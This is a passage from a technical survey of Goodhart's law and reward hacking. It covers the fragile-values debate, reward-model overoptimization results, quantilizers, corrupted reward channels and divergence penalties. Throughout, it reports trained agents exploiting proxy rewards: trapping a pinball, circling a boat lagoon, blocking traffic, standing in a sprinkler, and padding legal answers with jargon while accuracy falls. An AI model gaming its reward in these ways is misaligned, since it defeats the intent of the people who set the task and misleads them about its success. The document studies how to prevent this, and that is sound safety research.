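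A limit on the error of every plan covers regressional and extremal Goodhart, because it applies to noisy and extreme plans too. It covers causal Goodhart only if U and V both evaluate a plan together with all the effects of carrying it out. A limit based on observing an undisturbed system doesn't meet that requirement. A limit that treats the error on each plan as fixed doesn't cover adversarial Goodhart, since other agents can create new errors after they learn which measure counts. A limit on the average error under μ doesn't, by itself, protect a maximizer from any of the four.

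### The dispute over fragile values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by goals without a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines minds with all but one part of human value. A mind without boredom replays a single optimized experience forever. Another has the feeling of making discoveries but doesn't care whether they are real. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that human value has more than one part whose absence alone would ruin the future, though he doesn't claim this of every part.

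Katja Grace replies in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that these examples all omit something entirely, a mistake people make when they write definitions by hand. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A model that has learned from many faces makes smaller mistakes, and the faces it generates usually look very much like real ones. Grace expects learned values to be near misses of this kind and doubts that a near miss would destroy everything of value.

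Yudkowsky and Grace have different kinds of error in mind. Yudkowsky's omissions resemble y in the example above. They do little harm while the missing attribute stays near its usual level, but unlimited harm once an agent trades it away. Grace's near misses are errors that stay small. If they stay small for every outcome the agent could bring about, the 2ε bound applies and Grace is right.

But the comparison with faces supports only the weaker claim that typical outputs are good. A face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the image with the highest face score. Good samples are evidence of low average error under μ, but low average error doesn't protect a maximizer. One commenter on Grace's post makes a similar objection, expecting any maximizer to find and exploit bugs in its model of human morality.

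Grace also argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually, people can correct them, and the outcome depends on whether correction is faster than the growth of AI influence. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy and needs similar conditions. Grace accepts that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI took over the world suddenly, but doubts that all value would be lost even then.

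A more recent essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, describes a version of the worry that doesn't depend on a missing attribute. Training might produce a tangle of strange drives that lead to good behaviour on training inputs but catastrophic behaviour on unfamiliar ones or in more powerful systems. The error would then be small under μ and large elsewhere. The essay takes this concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does.

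### Evidence from trained systems

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score, the "gold" reward, served as V. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. Then they optimized language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

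The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. The gain in gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

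Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward declined more slowly. Larger language models didn't overoptimize more than small ones, which surprised the researchers. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak for it, and they advise against extrapolating to systems capable of it. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

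Later experiments showed the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on language models trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

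The decline can be much steeper. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs in the same order.

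*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared several proxies trained on the same preference data with two gold reward models from different families. After reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. This result is reassuring about typical answers but is weaker evidence about the worst ones, because a few very bad answers can leave an average almost unchanged.

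## Quantilizers: a cap on how often any plan is chosen

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that stops an agent from putting all its probability on a plan that is rare under μ, as the maximizer does in the worked case. An agent that follows the rule, called a q-quantilizer, ranks plans by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under μ. It then samples one of them in proportion to its probability under μ. If the cutoff falls partway through a plan's probability, only the part inside the top fraction counts. With q = 1 the agent draws from μ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the plans that μ can produce.

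A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw many plans from μ, score them, and choose at random among the top fraction q.

### The guarantee

Restricting μ to its top fraction multiplies the probability of each plan there by 1/q and reduces the probability of the others to zero. So for every plan x,

π(x) ≤ μ(x)/q.

Let c(x) be a hidden cost that is never negative, and let k be its average under μ. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

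Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ μ(x) c(x) = k/q.

The average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of a draw from μ, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times that of a draw from μ, as MIRI explains in its summary of Taylor's paper. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are costly or what the cost consists of. If c is 1 for plans that lead to a catastrophe and 0 for the rest, the bound limits the probability of a catastrophe. If c is the overestimate, the average true value is at least the average score minus k/q.

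For the 1,000 plans, the average overestimate under μ is k = 0.102, and different values of q give:

| q | Chance of the last plan | Average score | Average overestimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.204 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.22% | 0.78 | 0.227 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.96 | 1.02 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.10 | 10.2 | −9.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2 | 102 | −100 |

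The average overestimate equals the bound, k/q, in every row because the only overestimated plan has the highest score and so always falls in the top fraction. If the errors were the same size on every plan, the average overestimate would stay at k for any q.

True value peaks at 0.551, near q = 0.45. A quantilizer beats a random draw from μ when q is between about 0.2 and 1, but does worse than the draw when q is smaller. When the proxy never underestimates a plan, as here, the loss relative to a random draw is at most k(1/q − 1) minus the gain in average score. At q = 0.5, the score rises by 0.251 and the overestimate by 0.102, so true value improves by 0.149. At q = 0.1, the score rises by 0.459 and the overestimate by 0.918, so true value falls by 0.459.

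The quantilizer's advantage over a maximizer grows as the bad plan becomes rarer and worse. In the version with ten million plans, the maximizer gets about minus a million every time, while a 0.5-quantilizer averages about 0.55. The guarantee covers only the average, so one draw in five million still gives minus a million.

### The best reply to an adversary

Taylor also proved that no other rule can do better under the same cap. Suppose an agent picks some plan x with more than 1/q times its probability under μ. An adversary can then set c(x) = k/μ(x) and the cost of every other plan to zero. The average cost under μ is still k, but the agent's average cost is more than k/q. An agent that wants to keep its average cost within k/q, whatever the cost function is, must therefore obey the cap on every plan. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under the cap because it gives the best-scoring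 plans as much probability as the cap allows before moving to lower-scoring ones.

In a 2016 post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor restated this as a problem of learning from an imperfect score. The agent knows the score U and that its average error under μ is at most k, and an adversary chooses the true value V within that limit. The adversary gains nothing by making plans better than they look, so it uses all the allowed error to make them worse. For any distribution π, the worst average true value is the average score minus k times the largest density ratio of π to μ. Some quantilizer always maximizes this worst-case value. If the maximum is negative and doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should do nothing.

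The result depends on randomness. An agent that always picks the same plan x has a density ratio of 1/μ(x), which is very large when there are many plans. If μ gives x no probability, the loss has no limit. Adding a reward for imitating people doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy score and imitation reward may still always pick the same plan. Penalties on KL or chi-squared divergence limit density ratios on average instead of capping each one.

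Best-of-n sampling is close to quantilizing. The agent can return plan x only if x is among its n draws, which happens with probability at most nμ(x), so best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But it achieves a lower score under that cap. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that best-of-n beats a draw from the base distribution at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 10 that is 91%, compared with 95% for a 0.1-quantilizer. In the worked case, best-of-10 picks the last plan almost as often as the 0.1-quantilizer, but has a lower average score (0.92 against 0.96) and a lower true value (−0.10 against −0.06).

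### Choosing q

One way to choose q is to set a limit, r, on the average overestimate. *Embedded Agency* explains that setting q = k/r guarantees the average stays within that limit. Another way is to choose the q with the highest guaranteed value, which is the average score minus k/q. This q can be found by starting with the highest-scoring plans and adding the next one as long as its score is above the value guaranteed so far. In the worked case, this stops around plan 551, whose score of 0.551 matches the guaranteed value.

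If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). When the average overestimate k is 0.01, the best q is 0.14 and the guaranteed value is 0.86; when k is 0.0001, they are 0.014 and 0.986. For these scores, imitation is best when k is 0.5 or more. Imitation is also best when the scores are nearly all the same, because selection then raises the possible overestimate while barely improving the score.

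A value for k can come from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. People can obtain one by testing the proxy on fresh draws from μ and adding a margin for sampling error. A loose bound is safe but makes the agent give up value unnecessarily. If the bound is nine times too high, for example, the formula above makes q three times too large.

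If the proxy gives each plan a range of plausible values instead of a single score, and the bound limits how badly those ranges miss on average, the best distribution isn't always a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out plans at the top of the ranking because their values are too uncertain.

Underestimating k is more dangerous. If the designers in the worked case believed that k was 0.001, they would choose q = 0.045, and the agent's average true value would be −1.27. They could easily make this mistake, because an inspector who checks 100 plans has a 90% chance of finding no error.

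It is also tempting to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* compares the risk level to a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the worked case, the average score rises steadily as q falls, so anyone watching only the score would see no reason to stop at 0.45.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves true reward. It distinguishes four patterns as selection gets stronger: true reward can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. If it falls throughout, any selection is harmful and the best choice is q = 1.

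### When hidden benefits conceal hidden costs

The k/q bound requires a limit on the proxy's overestimates, with no offset for its underestimates. In practice, people may know only that ordinary plans turn out about as well as the proxy predicts on average. This is weaker knowledge, because large underestimates of some plans can cancel large overestimates of others in the average.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied this weaker assumption. He writes true value as V = U + I, where I is a hidden reward that can be positive or negative, and assumes only that the average of I under μ is at least −k. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how large I can be on a single plan:

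| Limit on hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c on every plan | Quantilizing | Average score of the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c on every plan | Imitation or maximization, whichever guarantees more | Average score under μ − k, or highest score − c |
| None | Imitation | Average score under μ − k |

When the upper limit c is 0, the proxy never underestimates a plan, and the guarantee is the same as Taylor's. A small positive c weakens the guarantee considerably, because each plan outside the top fraction can then have a hidden benefit of c, which allows larger hidden costs inside that fraction while the average stays at −k. In the worked case with q = 0.5, raising c from 0 to 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 0.55 to 0.45.

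If hidden reward has only a lower limit, a maximizer is fairly safe, because its plan can't be worse than its score by more than c. A quantilizer guarantees no more than the better of the two alternatives. Suppose the agent picks one plan less often, relative to μ, than any other. The adversary can give that plan a large benefit and every other plan the full penalty of c, and the average under μ will still look acceptable.

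Without any limit, an adversary can assign enormous harm to a plan that the agent picks more often than μ does, and enormous benefit to one that it picks less often. These cancel under μ but not under π. Exact imitation of μ is therefore the only strategy with any guarantee.

Given these results, it matters whether ordinary behaviour has large effects that happen to cancel. A minor decision might have distant consequences that are very good or very bad, depending on details that people never notice. Drawing from μ would then keep both the benefits and the harms, but a quantilizer might keep or multiply the harms while losing the benefits. MIRI lists such cases, in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

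In a post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully autonomous agent with a general task probably faces unlimited hidden costs and benefits. Quantilizing looks more promising for narrower tasks that meet several conditions. It must be enough to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator, people must have put everything important into the proxy or the demonstrations, and the agent must not make unseen benefits rarer. The proxy must also reward better plans enough to justify departing from imitation. Carey left open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

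### Three experiments

Carey tested the idea in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on a hill as quickly as possible. The proxy rewards being far to the right, and a maximizer learned to stay on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewards leaning forward, and a maximizer leaned until it fell over.
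- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score. A maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely, although the designer didn't want points earned that way.

The base distributions came from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 attempts), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To build the quantilizers, Carey trained neural networks to imitate only the attempts with the highest proxy scores.

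The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers in all three environments, but they outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden reward was never positive, so the experiments are a weak test of the theorem. The theorem also assumes exact access to μ, but the networks only approximated the quantilizer from a limited number of examples. For example, the top 1% of the Hopper data is only about 38 attempts.

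### Behaviour over many steps

If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, the cap compounds, so the agent can choose a particular sequence up to (1/q)^T times as often as μ does. With q = 0.5 and T = 10, that is 1,024 times. To keep the overall factor at 2 over ten steps, the agent could discard only the worst 7% of options at each step.

If an agent quantilizes complete plans instead of individual choices, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under μ, but the average score is lower. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q is 1/8. If it quantilizes each choice separately, its total score averages 1.875, but some pairs of choices become 64 times as likely as under μ. If it quantilizes pairs, none becomes more than eight times as likely, but the average total falls to 1.67.

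Quantilizing each choice separately is safe when the choices don't influence each other and the hidden cost is the sum of each step's cost, because each step's cost then rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If early actions affect later states, the agent can instead cap its occupancy measure at 1/q times that of the trusted policy for every state and action. If the hidden cost averages k per step under the trusted policy, it then averages at most k/q under the agent's policy. The cap is a linear constraint on occupancy, so linear programming can find the policy with the highest proxy return that satisfies it.

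Hidden costs don't always add up this way. In Taylor's extreme example, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and μ makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. The agent can't make any single trade more than twice as likely as μ does, but the whole sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI. A cap on complete plans would prevent this, because μ almost never produces that sequence.

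### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reached a related guarantee from a different assumption. They studied agents whose observed reward can be wrong in some states because of a software bug, a faulty sensor or tampering by the agent. They assumed a limit on the number of corrupt states, at most m out of N, rather than on the average error, and that all true and observed rewards lie between 0 and 1.

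Some such limit is necessary because, if any state can be corrupt in any way, every possible world has a counterpart with the same observations and exactly the opposite true rewards. An agent can't tell the two apart, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Even with few corrupt states, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have nearly the maximum regret. So can a Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and tries to correct for it. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They assume that the agent can reach and remain in any state and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more, for every δ. At least (1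 − δ)N states then qualify, and at most m of them are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing, so the average true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

Setting δ = 1 − √(m/N) maximizes this, and the regret is then at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

Counting errors is enough to bound the harm only when the damage from each error is limited. The worked case has one bad plan in a thousand, which is also 0.1%, but it breaks the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the same threshold, the agent would choose among 32 plans. Their average value would be 0.95 if the last plan were worth 0, but it is worth −100, so the average is −2.17.

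The agent must also randomize over the right set of options. If one corrupt state gives the highest observed reward and most actions lead to it, an agent that randomizes over actions will nearly always end up there. Randomizing over high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because most of them may get their reward from that state. Everitt and colleagues describe a general quantilizer that groups policies by where their rewards come from, but it is too demanding to run in practice.

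The simpler agent was also tested on a grid of 25 tiles, including a corrupt one that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard reinforcement learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. At its best setting, the quantilizing agent averaged the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, its true reward was at most 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to choose the corrupt tile stayed on it.

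### Where a trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The usual answer is recorded human behaviour, but records cover a limited number of cases, so a practical system would probably draw from a model trained to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that one can build a quantilizer by sampling from such a model under suitable conditions, but expresses doubt that quantilizing adds much safety.

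The doubt is reasonable if quantilizing is compared with sampling from the model itself, since q = 1 always has the tightest cap. Quantilizing is meant to be safer than an unrestricted search for high scores, but it carries over the model's mistakes. If the model produces a harmful plan that people would never choose once in 10,000 draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could choose that plan 10% of the time.

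*Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI's summary offers the partial reply that building a maximizer is itself a plan, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it if it is rare under μ. But it might not be rare if the agent imitates AI developers.

### Very small q and the cost of caution

Another objection is that a quantilizer with a very small q is just an optimizer with a limit on the complexity of its plans. Suppose μ consists of random strategies, so that a particular strategy with an n-bit description occurs about once in 2ⁿ draws. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ can then do about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, n bits plus a small constant are enough to specify a strategy in the top 2⁻ⁿ of μ by giving its position on a pseudorandom list. If a useful plan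 takes 20 bits to describe, q has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee allows a millionfold increase in hidden harm.

The objection is strong when μ is random behaviour. Almost all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so finding a useful one takes extreme selection. The objection is much weaker when good plans are already common in μ. If people operating a robot by remote control make coffee half the time, choosing from the best quarter of their attempts should beat their usual performance. The cap is then 4, or only two bits of selection.

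The same consideration affects how much performance a quantilizer gives up. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that conservative optimization significantly reduces performance and did not expect it to be worth the loss. It also noted that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tested in frontier systems, and called for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance.

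In the worked case, the best quantilizer averages only 0.55, while the best plan is worth 0.999. The loss can be smaller when many good plans score almost as well as the exploit. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which a trained agent scored points by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so they estimate that a quantilizer could choose among many winning strategies by giving up about 20% of the score. On a task that people almost never complete, a quantilizer will usually fail unless q is very small.

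## Penalties for departing from trusted behaviour

A quantilizer obeys a hard cap on how much more often than μ it picks any plan. Developers of language models usually do something softer. They let the agent pick any plan as often as it likes, but subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from μ. The agent then maximizes

(average of U under π) − β × (distance between π and μ),

where β sets the price of moving away. The usual distance is KL divergence. Whether such a penalty limits the harm from a wrong U depends on the distance, and the right distance depends on what people know about the errors.

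### Matching the distance to the errors

Let e(x) = U(x) − V(x) be the error on plan x. Write E_μ and E_π for averages under μ and π. The agent's average error exceeds the ordinary one by

E_π[e] − E_μ[e] = Σ (π(x) − μ(x)) × (e(x) − E_μ[e]).

Subtracting the constant E_μ[e] on the right changes nothing, because the differences π − μ add up to zero. Now divide the first factor in each term by √μ(x) and multiply the second by it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other, which gives

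E_π[e] ≤ E_μ[e] + σ × √χ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error under μ, and χ² = Σ (π(x) − μ(x))²/μ(x) is the chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals the average density ratio π/μ over the plans the agent picks, minus 1. For a quantilizer, that ratio is 1/q for every plan it picks, so the divergence is 1/q − 1.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/μ(x)), in units called nats. The matching inequality, named after Donsker and Varadhan, holds for any t > 0:

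E_π[e] ≤ (KL + log E_μ[exp(t e)]) / t.

To prove it, let ν be the distribution that multiplies each μ(x) by exp(t e(x)) and rescales the total to one. The KL divergence of π from ν is KL − t E_π[e] + log E_μ[exp(t e)]. This is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t limits the average error to σ√(2 KL), so a KL of 2 nats limits it to 2σ.

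The KL inequality is useful only if E_μ[exp(t e)] is finite for some t, which is a much stronger requirement than a finite standard deviation. The less people know about the errors, the stricter the distance has to be:

| What people know about the errors under μ | What the agent must limit | Ceiling on its average error |
|---|---|---|
| No error exceeds ε | Nothing | ε |
| E_μ[exp(t e)] is finite for some t > 0 | KL divergence | (KL + log E_μ[exp(t e)]) / t |
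| The mean and standard deviation σ | Chi-squared divergence | Mean + σ√χ² |
| Only the average overestimate k | Largest density ratio | k times that ratio |

The last row is the quantilizer's k/q bound.

In the 1,000-plan case, the error has a mean of 0.102 and a standard deviation of 3.22. A 0.1-quantilizer has χ² = 9, so the chi-squared inequality limits its average error to 0.102 + 3.22 × 3, or about 9.8. The density cap gives 1.02, which is the actual value. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the KL inequality gives about 44. Each limit has to cover the worst agent that satisfies it:

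| Limit | Most often the agent could pick the last plan | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 1.02 |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 9.6% | 9.8 |
| KL at most 2.30 nats | 43% | 44 |

The density cap doesn't always give the tightest bound. If the proxy overestimated every plan by exactly 0.102, σ would be zero, and the chi-squared inequality would limit the average error to 0.102 whatever the agent did, while the density cap would only limit it to 1.02.

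The two penalties also differ in how strongly the best policy favours high-scoring plans. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each plan's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a limit on chi-squared, the factor is proportional to the amount by which U exceeds some threshold, and is zero below it. If the threshold is 0 and β is 1, a plan that scores 100 gets 100 times the factor of a plan that scores 1 under the chi-squared rule, and about 10⁴³ times under the KL rule. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) moves between the two rules from prompt to prompt, and leans towards chi-squared when many candidate answers score close to the maximum.

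Staying close to μ limits harm even if the proxy is useless. Applying the chi-squared inequality to −V instead of e shows that the loss against the average of μ is at most σ_V√χ², where σ_V is the standard deviation of true value under μ. But a tight limit on loss leaves the agent little room to improve. In the worked case σ_V is 3.19, so keeping the loss below 0.1 requires a χ² of about 0.001, and an agent that close to μ can raise its average score by only about 0.009. To move further from μ, the agent needs some assurance that the proxy is informative.

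### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues get this assurance from their correlation condition. Let μ(s, a) now be the occupancy measure of a trusted base policy and d(s, a) that of the agent. Standardize both reward functions under μ by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and call the results z_U and z_V. Then U is an r-correlated proxy if

E_μ[z_U × z_V] = r, with r > 0.

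A reward model that predicts well on ordinary behaviour meets this condition. If its mean squared error under μ is at most ε times the variance of V, where ε < 1, then r is at least 1 − ε.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement over the base policy, with each gain in units of its own standard deviation under μ:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in U − √((1 − r²) χ²(d, μ)) ].

The proof applies the chi-squared inequality with z_U − r z_V as the error. Under μ this quantity has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so its average under d is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

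The theorem requires that the agent never do anything the base policy never does. Otherwise the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so the condition holds, but χ² becomes extremely large if the agent favors texts that the base model almost never writes.

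A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor 1/r. The gain in U can't exceed √χ² (by the same inequality), so the guaranteed gain in V is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With χ² = 1, this limit is 0.63 standard deviations for r = 0.9 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

The guarantee is positive only if the gain in U exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², which requires a high correlation r when selection is strong. If scores are spread evenly, the correlation must be above 0.5 for a 0.5-quantilizer, 0.85 for a 0.1-quantilizer, and 0.985 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

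In the version of the worked case where the last plan is worth −50, r is only 0.016. The theorem still guarantees that an agent that picks plans with probability proportional to score and μ will beat μ by at least 0.007, and the actual gain is 0.015. For a 0.5-quantilizer, the theorem allows a loss of up to 14.6, but the quantilizer gains 0.20. The bound is loose, and Liu and colleagues replace it with the exact worst case, which the next section derives.

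A positive guarantee may also be impossible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy in both U and V, yet no policy has a positive guarantee. In these environments, part of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which the agent can't influence. They also construct environments, again for every r, in which maximizing the guarantee leads to the truly best policy. In either case, an agent that maximizes the guarantee exactly does no worse than the base policy, because copying the base policy already gives a guarantee of zero.

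### Why small changes in action add up

Language-model training usually penalizes differences in action probabilities, averaged over the situations the agent encounters, whereas the penalty in the theorem is on differences in occupancy. The two penalties can be very different over many steps.

Suppose an agent starts in a good state and can move to a bad one that it never leaves. At each step in the good state, the base policy moves with probability 1% and the agent moves with probability 2%. With γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time in the good state is 50% under the base policy and 34% under the agent's policy. The average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only about 0.001 nats, and the average chi-squared divergence is 0.003. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.11, more than thirty times as large.

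The gap widens with the horizon. Suppose the base policy moves with probability 1 − γ and the agent with twice that. As γ approaches 1, the share of time spent in the good state approaches a half for the base policy and a third for the agent, while the average action penalty approaches zero. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that for any correlation r below 1, any penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities, and any increasing way of scaling that penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the base policy after the penalty but has a lower true return.

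The theorem fixes the penalty before the environment, and this order matters. The discounted sum of the per-step KL divergences is 1/(1 − γ) times their average, and it is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. A penalty that grows with the horizon in this way can therefore also limit the occupancy divergence. In the example, the sum is 0.13 nats and the occupancy divergence is 0.06 nats.

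For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the action and occupancy divergences are the same because the prompt doesn't depend on the chatbot. Even if each token counts as a separate action, the summed KL divergences are equal because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ when developers train language models on long conversations or tool use.

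### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where maximizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour:

- In the traffic simulator, an autonomous car raises the average speed by stopping on the on-ramp and blocking the cars behind it, so that traffic on the highway never has to slow down for them.
- In pandemic mitigation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
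- In glucose monitoring, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- In language-model training, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion stands in for V.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true return over five runs, at whichever penalty strength worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

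| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

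The glucose results fit the theory best. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty prevented this and recovered most of the possible improvement, compared with only about a fifth in the pandemic simulator.

Chi-squared beat KL as an occupancy penalty in every environment except the pandemic simulator. In the language-model runs, its advantage was mainly reliability. A separate language model rated the chi-squared model above the base model 52.8% of the time in the median run, and the KL model above the base model 51.5% of the time. All the chi-squared runs scored between 52% and 54%, while one KL run scored only 12%. Chi-squared was also less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength. It improved on the base model over a hundredfold range of strengths,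 compared with only about a threefold range for KL.

These comparisons favor the penalties in one respect, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength. A designer who can't see V would have to guess it. The theorem's recommended strength is σ_U√(1 − r²), where σ_U is the standard deviation of the proxy under μ. In each of the four environments that didn't involve language models, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty had a strength of 0.2σ_U, which would be the recommended value if r were 0.98. In the traffic simulator, a quarter of that strength gave a return of −54, nearly as bad as no penalty.

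With a penalty strength of σ_U, which is enough for any positive correlation, the glucose agent's median return was −113, well below the base policy's −73. For an agent that maximizes the penalized score exactly, the theorem rules this out even if the penalty is stronger than necessary, so the cause is probably imperfect training or a poor estimate of the divergence. No formula gives the occupancy divergence directly in these environments, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and converted its output into density ratios. To keep training stable, they limited the size of the penalty and dropped the most extreme 1% of estimates at each end. This trimming removes rare, large ratios, on which chi-squared divergence depends heavily.

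### When a few errors are enormous

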